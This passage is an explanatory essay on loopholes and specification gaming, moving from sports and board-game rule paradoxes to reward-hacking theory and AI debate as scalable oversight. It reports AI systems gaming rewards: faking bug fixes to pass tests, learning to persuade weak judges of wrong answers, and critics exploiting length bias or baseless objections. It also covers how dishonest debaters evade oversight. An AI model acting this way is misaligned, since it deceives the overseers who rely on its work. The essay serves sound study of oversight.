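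Officials have sometimes been stricter than FIFA was with Barbados. In the women's doubles at the 2012 Olympics, badminton pairs from China and South Korea had already qualified for the knockout rounds when they met. The loser would avoid a second Chinese pair until the final, so both tried to lose. Another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then also tried to lose their match. Officials disqualified all eight players for not trying to win.

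## Why written rules leave gaps

A better clause would have fixed the Caribbean Cup's double-goal rule. Other gaps are harder to close, and some recur no matter how carefully people write the rules.

### Rules that contradict each other

In 1997, Koji Nuida composed a shogi problem called "The Last Judgment", in which two sensible rules give opposite winners. One bans giving checkmate with a dropped pawn, and under the other, a player who keeps giving check loses when a position arises for the fourth time.

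Kindai University's lecture goes through the problem move by move. The attacker gives check on every move and chases the defender's king around a loop. At the end of the loop, the attacker's bishop gives check from a distance, and the defender blocks it by dropping a pawn directly in front of the attacker's king. The pawn also gives check. The attacker's king has nowhere to go, so the attacker must take the pawn with the bishop. The capture gives check again and restores the position from 18 moves earlier, counting both players' moves.

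When the defender drops the pawn for the third time, the attacker would lose by taking it, because the capture would cause the fourth repetition. The result now depends on whether the drop is checkmate. If a capture that loses the game doesn't count as an escape, the drop is checkmate and therefore illegal, so the defender loses. If the capture does count, the drop is legal, and the attacker has to take the pawn and lose.

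According to the lecture, the Japan Shogi Association's rules do not settle this. Yamaguchi and Miura were still discussing it in letters from 2010 and 2011. Miura had proposed a philosophical answer in a book, but Yamaguchi wanted more time to think and wrote that shogi still had grey areas between legal and illegal.

Neither rule is badly worded, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. A rulebook with 10 rules has 45 pairs to check, and one with 100 has 4,950.

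A 1972 chess puzzle relies on a similar interaction. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook jumps to the king's other side. This is allowed only if neither piece has moved before. In the puzzle, a white pawn reaches the far end of the white king's file (column) and becomes a rook. This new rook has never moved, so White castles vertically. The king goes up two squares, the rook comes down next to it, and Black is in checkmate.

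FIDE's 1930 laws already prevented this move by keeping the king on its own rank (row). The lecture repeats a popular story that officials closed the loophole in 1972 by requiring the king and rook to stand on the same rank, but the gap existed only in the shortened version of the rule that most players learn. A programmer who worked from that version would create a real loophole.

Rulebooks tend to omit situations that almost never happen. Shogi, for instance, has no rule for a player without a legal move. The lecture points out that people can agree on an extra rule when they need one, but a program has only the rules in its code.

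### A score that stands in for the aim

Even a rulebook without contradictions can reward the wrong thing. Specification gaming often begins with a flawed score, though *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also includes cases where the score is reasonable and the system exploits a bug in its surroundings.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a stand-in score is safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are complete plans for how a system behaves in every situation. A policy may involve chance. If J(π) is what policy π earns on average, the aim and the score are hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

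J_aim(π) > J_aim(π′) and J_score(π) < J_score(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, the aim and the score are unhackable.

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to fix a bug and scores it by the tests its code passes. The system can fake a fix by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

| Policy | Value to the developer | Score on known tests | Score on secret tests |
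|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Report that it cannot fix it | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake a fix | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the tests are known, faking scores higher than an honest report but is worth less, so the score is hackable. Keeping the tests secret solves this, because faking and honest reporting then score the same, and a worse policy never scores higher than a better one.

The problem returns if the system can act at random. Suppose it fixes the bug 30% of the time and otherwise fakes a fix. On average, this is worth 3 and scores 3 on the secret tests, while the honest report is worth 4 and scores 0. The less valuable option also scores higher at any other success rate above zero and below 40%. A system trained on these tests would learn to always submit something, even when an honest report would be more useful.

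Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score close to the maximum, because there is still room for small changes.

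With a finite set of policies, those small changes may not be available. Skalse and colleagues show that a score can then be unhackable without being constant or copying the aim's ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies must not all lie on a single line, a condition missing from the original theorem. If they are all mixtures of the same two behaviours, for example, any reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along that line.

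This guarantees that a safe score exists, but not that a designer will find it. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot earns one point for each room it cleans. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the score is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the score is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. The designer would have to know the owner's values quite precisely to tell these cases apart.

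The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A score counts as hackable even if the system would never find the harmful policy. It also counts as hackable if an excellent policy scores badly, even one the system is unlikely to find, such as a solution to climate change for a robot learning to wash dishes.

Later work narrows the question. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the one that scores best and a reference policy, and gives conditions under which the score doesn't reverse their order. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a single setting that controls how strongly a system optimises its score, such as how many answers it generates before picking the highest-scoring one. As this setting increases, under general conditions, the true reward either moves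 in one direction throughout or changes direction just once. If it rises and then falls, optimising the score more strongly helps only up to the turning point.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to systems that plan using an imperfect model of the world. Even with the right reward, errors in the model can make a worse plan look better. A finite set of policies no longer guarantees a safe option, but the damage over short plans is limited when the errors are small. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the designer accepts such reversals of up to 1 point. If the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the paper's formula guarantees safety for plans of up to about 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends this to only about 101 steps.

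The harm a flawed objective can do also depends on the system's abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. An untrained robot just falls over, while a very capable one can rearrange the world to suit a bad objective. Limiting the system's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results. These results concern an abstract model and do not show how close any existing system is to the dangerous level.

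### Rules that combine several criteria

Voting rules have a gap even though everyone knows exactly what they measure. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result, or in some situation a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

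Suppose five people choose between A, B and C. Whichever option has the most first places wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties.

| Number of voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 1 | C, B, A |

If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, which is the last voter's least favourite result. By putting B first instead, that voter makes B win 3–2.

A majority vote between only two options avoids this. So does drawing one ballot at random and following it, since a false ranking can then only hurt the person who submits it. But drawing a ballot makes the result depend on luck, as the forecasting lottery does.

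The theorem also applies when developers train an AI model on several people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a training method with k raters never rewards lying, its worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is at least (k − 1)/k on the paper's scale, or 0.9 with ten raters. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to manipulate a particular vote. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which applies the same ideas to AI leaderboards, notes that manipulation is a practical threat only if someone can work out how to do it.

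Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that legal loopholes have a similar origin. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, he compares them to "killer amendments" in a parliament. A majority may prefer a bill to the existing law, and an amended version to the original bill, but still prefer the existing law to the amended version. Opponents can therefore defeat a popular bill by adding a popular amendment. Katz thinks that judging options by several legal criteria is like combining the votes of several members, so people can change the legal outcome by changing which options are compared.

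Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, formalize this as a theorem. In one of their examples, criminals pressure someone to help rob a bank. The law excuses the person for helping if the alternative is severe pain, but not if it is only the loss of a manuscript. The law also lets people choose between pain and losing a manuscript, because the choice affects nobody else.

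| Choice | What is legal |
|---|---|
| Help or suffer pain | Either |
| Suffer pain or lose the manuscript | Either |
| Help or lose the manuscript | Only losing the manuscript |

No single ranking of the three options fits this table. The first two rows would make all three options equal, but the third row puts losing the manuscript above helping.

Now suppose all three options are available. If helping is illegal, the person can make it legal by getting rid of the manuscript beforehand, so that the only options left are helping and suffering pain. If helping is legal, someone who risks losing only a manuscript can gain the right to help by arranging to be threatened with pain as well. Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system avoids both tricks only if it follows one fixed ranking of everything people might do. They argue that no reasonable legal system does. In bankruptcy, for instance,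 people can sometimes move money into a protected pension and then legally leave their debts unpaid.

In shogi, Tanigawa's unpromoted bishop similarly made a pawn drop legal by giving the opponent an extra option.

The link with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is looser because that theorem is about lying, whereas the debtor with the pension can, as Katz and Sandroni point out, do everything openly. Katz's argument relies more on the economist Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining several rankings into one, and on parliamentary tactics like the killer amendment.

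Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, also claims that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules covering too much or too little. The theorem cannot establish this, because it proves only that some loopholes exist, not how many. Vertical castling is a counterexample, because the shortened rule covers a rook it should exclude and no criteria compete. The same is true of the scoring formula that counts a dead Go stone as alive.

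The theorem also doesn't explain why a particular loophole stays open after everyone knows about it. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people like to appear to follow norms while evading them. A commenter on *More Random Hypocrisy* replies that this explanation is unnecessary if loopholes are logically inevitable. But Hanson could be right even if loopholes are inevitable, since legislators still choose which ones to tolerate.

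Lawmakers can try to stop these tricks by looking at the options people used to have. Under such a rule, someone who deliberately gave up an escape route could not claim self-defence. People can respond by preparing earlier, so lawmakers have to look further and further back. Katz and Sandroni prove that the only complete solution is to make each act legal or illegal regardless of the alternatives. The law would then have to treat killing in self-defence like any other killing.

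### Precise rules and broad standards

Another way to deal with gaps is to write less in advance and let someone judge afterwards. "Drive no faster than 90 km/h" is a precise rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a broad standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares them partly by cost. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply. If a rule costs $1,000 to write and $1 per case to apply, and a standard costs $100 to write and $10 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper only after 100 cases. Standards therefore suit rare situations, which are also the ones that rule-writers tend to miss.

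In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. Almost all contracts between people are incomplete, but courts and shared customs fill in the missing terms. A worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if nobody mentioned it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

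Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of such contracts to AI. A system divides its effort between several qualities, but the developer measures only some of them. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the developer measures one, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the system gives equal weight to the developer's measurements and real aims, then in the model it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality instead of 50%. If the measurements get 90% of the weight, this rises to 99%.

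Giving the system more tools makes the problem worse, because developers need to check how each tool works alone and how the tools work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 things to check, and 20 create 210. A developer who can do only three checks per tool would cover 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20.

In the model, the same qualities always go unmeasured. After the work is finished, a developer could instead choose at random which qualities to inspect, so that neglecting any of them would carry some risk. This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it works only if the inspector can recognise poor work.

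In Go, a fair score depends on who judges which stones are dead. The pass attack fails if human players agree on the dead stones, but KataGo would be a poor substitute for them because it would usually misjudge the ring in a cyclic attack.

Larger penalties cannot fully make up for a poor judge. Suppose breaking a standard gains a system 1 point. The judge flags a share d of violations, but also a share f of honest work, and each flag costs p points. Honesty is the better choice only if

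(d − f) × p > 1

If breaking a rule gains a system 1 point, a judge who flags 90% of violations and 10% of honest work needs a penalty above 1.25 points to deter violations. A judge who flags 30% of violations and 20% of honest work needs a penalty above 10 points, and honest systems would then lose more than 2 points on average. If a judge understands the work so poorly that both are flagged equally often, no penalty will deter violations.

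## Debate and other games a weak judge can referee

A judge who cannot tell good work from bad may still be able to settle a dispute between two experts. The rules have to make the experts narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to check.

### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers. Alice says it is 51,300, and Bob says it is 51,200, which is correct. The judge can add two numbers or look up one entry, but doesn't have time to add up the whole list.

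The judge asks Alice for the total of each half. Her two answers must add up to 51,300, or the judge will notice. Since the true totals add up to 51,200, at least one of her answers is wrong. Bob says which half he disputes, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,740 | 25,640 |
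| 2 | 256 | 12,910 | 12,810 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 2 | 203 | 103 |
| 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

After ten rounds, only one number is left. Alice says it is 147, Bob says it is 47, and the judge checks the list. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry, while adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. For a billion numbers, 30 rounds would be enough.

The method works because if a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too. Not every claim divides this way. For example, a plan can be bad even though each step is sensible.

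The rules must also stop Alice from changing her answers. If she could wait for Bob to choose a half and then move the extra 100 to the other one, he would never catch her. The judge also needs a list that neither expert can alter. Irving, Christiano and Amodei note in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.

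Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to add up both halves himself. This is easy for sums but has turned out to be the hardest requirement to meet in other debates.

### Interactive proofs

Sometimes the judge needs only one expert. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited time questions an expert who has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge must run in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim, such as its square or cube. The judge may also toss coins. An honest expert must be able to convince the judge of a true claim, and no expert may have more than a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one.

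Suppose the 1,024 numbers come from a formula with ten variables, each either 0 or 1. Alice states the total. She then gives the judge a short formula, g(t), for the sum over the other nine variables when the first variable equals t. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) equals her stated total.

Bob would now have chosen between the halves t = 0 and t = 1. Without him, the judge picks a random value of t from about a million possibilities and asks Alice to justify g(t) for that value. If her total was false, her formula must differ from the true one. Two different quadratic formulas agree on at most two values of t, so the random value almost certainly exposes a difference. They repeat this for the other nine variables, and the judge then works out the original formula once. If the formula is at most quadratic in each variable, Alice gets away with a lie at most 20 times in a million. (The arithmetic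 wraps around at a large prime number, which keeps the numbers small.)

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, it can carry out a very long computation with a small amount of it. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits can step through 2^100 values.

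### Debate between two AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI through debate. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

To find out how much a weak judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can handle only problems that are easy to solve. If Alice may first make a statement, H can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

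Next, let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = "yes"

She needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a polynomial number of turns and a suitable H. A debate of that length therefore gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem if both sides play perfectly. Complexity theorists had studied judges who listen to competing experts since 1981, but Irving and colleagues applied the idea to training AI.

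The judge reads only one of the possible debates. If a debate has ten turns, and the debater whose turn it is can choose from ten statements, there are ten billion possible debates. Reading one is enough when both sides play perfectly, because neither could have done better by saying something else.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice cannot tell who is winning a difficult position, but can watch two experts finish the game and then count the score. The result shows who was winning only if the experts play well from that position. In the cyclic attack, KataGo lost from many positions it could have won, so a novice who went by the result would have misjudged them.

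The theorem therefore leaves open whether real debaters would be honest. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this holds. They ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a program that identified a digit from a few pixels, and two AI agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, so this was an easy test of honesty.

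### Why a move limit matters to the judge

Move limits in chess also affect what a weak judge can settle. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so complexity theorists study a version with N×N squares and ask how the difficulty grows with N. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the answer depends on whether the game has a move limit like the fifty-move rule.

With such a rule, every game ends after a number of moves that grows roughly as N² or N³. Working out who can force a win is then PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems in PSPACE). Two perfect players could settle the question by playing the position out, and a judge would only need to check that the moves are legal and count them.

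Without a limit, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, such as 2^N steps. A game might then last far longer than any judge could watch. Other forms of short debate wouldn't help either, unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

A short game can settle a question about a very long process. Regan's example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between pegs. Moving 64 rings takes 2^64 − 1 moves, more than 18 quintillion. But an expert can describe the middle of the process, when the largest ring moves, and an opponent can challenge the part before or after it. Each challenge halves the part in dispute, as with the list, so 64 rounds are enough.

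A move limit makes the judge's job possible by changing the question to who wins within the limit. One chess position with only seven pieces is a forced win that takes 545 moves. If the limit turns such a win into a draw, a judge watching the game cannot tell who would have won without the limit.

### How dishonest people exploited the debate rules

Starting in 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

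Early debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers changed the rules each time the dishonest debater found a way to exploit them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the main problems and repairs:

| What the dishonest debater did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and changed the subject | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round covers one disputed claim |
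| Made true claims that suggested something false | The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed what a word meant between rounds | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the earlier round |
| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim to discuss costs part of a debater's score |
| Gave overconfident probabilities | A proper scoring rule grades the probabilities |

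Words may not hold a debater to a claim as firmly as numbers do. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater claims that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each answer sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice.

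To stop this, the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent will dispute. If it answers yes, the two parts overlap, and if it answers no, the second part contains only one prime. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human trials a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

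The fee for choosing the next claim works like a rule against repetition. When the debater who chose was picked at random, a dishonest one could raise the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could settle.

The scoring rule addresses the incentive to overstate confidence, which also distorts forecasting contests. A debater who says 99.99% when the true probability is 98% looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time but scores worse on average.

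### Flaws that neither debater can find

The repairs did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, even though both may know it is there.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly prove that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, they would have to learn something about the factors. Repeating this for different values of X would eventually factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

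In the dispute over the list, this would be like Bob knowing that the total is wrong without being able to add up the halves. He would have to guess which half was wrong in every round. If the list had one wrong number, he would find it, on average, only once in 1,024 debates.

Formal logic gives a dishonest debater a general way to defend a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, because if A is true, it cannot imply something false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way, and after ten levels the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is flawed.

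If the judge sided with whoever says that there must be a mistake somewhere in an argument, a dishonest debater could defeat any long, correct argument by saying so. An honest debater often has to use a long argument because experts rely on experience and concepts that the judge lacks. In the physics debates, an expert might feel that one approach to a problem was suspiciously messy and have no way to prove it to the judge.

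Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so some flaws may have been easier to find than they seemed. They also doubted that the RSA example would fool a careful judge, who could see that one side was relying on a much harder problem.

The obfuscated arguments do not contradict the PSPACE theorem, because that theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic limits, a judge can essentially trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full.

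*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) works within that limit. It describes debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be impossibly long, even when an AI system could check its own version quickly.

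### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep debates short by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

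Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the false part. Here he can say that each part is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. If all ten parts were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

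In the full version, Alice divides the part she picked, and Bob gives new estimates for the smaller parts. Most rounds reward Alice for finding inconsistencies between Bob's old and new estimates. The judge checks only the last round, where the reward is largest, so Bob cannot gain by giving bad estimates in every round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob does not need much more computing power than Alice to find estimates she cannot reliably beat.

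The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every smaller claim that might come up and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each part has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error, even in the worst case.

Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of them would remove the majority. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the conclusion fail every time, so ρ is 4. An argument with 20 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 20. Alice may lose with such an argument even if it is correct, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. This instability can make the protocol reject true claims, but the protocol does not need stability to reject false ones.

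The list of 1,024 numbers is a poor fit. One wrong half makes the total wrong, so ρ is 2, and over ten rounds the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice falls to 1/2^11, or about 0.0005. Bob's estimates would have to be accurate enough for such a small reward to matter, and the computing required grows with the square of the accuracy. Adding up the list would take less computing. The number of parts per round also has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computing includes a factor that rises from 64 for two parts to about a billion for ten.

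An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the 2026 revision corrects it. A practical test of the theory was also discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI agents with this protocol on reading tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

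### Judges who cannot read the story

Most experiments test something simpler, which is whether a weak judge chooses the right answer more often after reading a debate. Many use questions about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that the software has checked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that the judge stands in for a non-expert, and that guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time.

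Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI models raised accuracy on such questions from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were chosen to be more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate, a benefit earlier work had failed to show.

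But a judge who cannot read the story needs quotations from it, and debaters who want to win will supply them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could see in full, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

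### Why judge accuracy can mislead

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer an AI system picks. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate on these problems without providing any oversight.

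They propose measuring how much better a system does by telling the truth. The agent score difference is

log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the system argues for that instead. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes both completely.

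This resembles the earlier condition for deterring violations, which depended on how much more often a judge flags bad work than honest work. When two identical systems debate and speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is honest, so the new measure is equivalent to a form of judge accuracy. The criticism therefore applies mainly to comparisons between debate and other methods. Judges do better in debate, where they always hear both sides, which is unsurprising because a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

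In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the highest agent score difference of any method. Consultancy did worse than ignoring the AI system, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The researchers had to instruct the systems to lie, and a system that had learned to lie through training might be better at it.

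### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates in which no model had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. One AI model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows the gain over having the proposer argue alone, measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

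| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results. The first and third pairs both have gaps of about nine points, but only the first gained much. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. This explanation is tentative because there are only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak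 judge?*, by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge needs some minimum level of ability.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. In theory, extra rounds let a judge settle harder questions, but these problems may not have been complicated enough to need them.

Very weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step, and compared this with debate. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. But a judge who relies on the consultants to reach agreement has little protection if they agree on something false.

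People may benefit from debate more than weak AI models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They had about half of the judges start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

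Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When several people's judgements were combined in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are clear improvements, but the judges remained unreliable, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also tested people on related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

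The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When similar models discussed a case as a panel, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

### Training against a weak judge

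In these experiments, the debaters could not adapt to the judge's weaknesses through training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debaters that could. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training a system on another AI model's grades.) They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed.

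In the debate version, the model learned to propose solutions and, in separate turns, to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. If six votes were in favour, the proposer got 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that trained on them directly.

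| What the training rewarded | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Approval by the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Approval by the judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Matching the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, having a critic kept the model's accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while the model's grades kept rising, because it was learning to persuade the judge of wrong answers. This matters on tasks without known answers, where developers would have no way to spot the peak and stop there. The model learned to fool an even weaker judge more quickly, but an extra round in which the proposer answered the critique made up for this.

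The critic also found a loophole in early runs. The judge favoured long answers, so the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with baseless objections, although the proposer's solutions still improved. One version of the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

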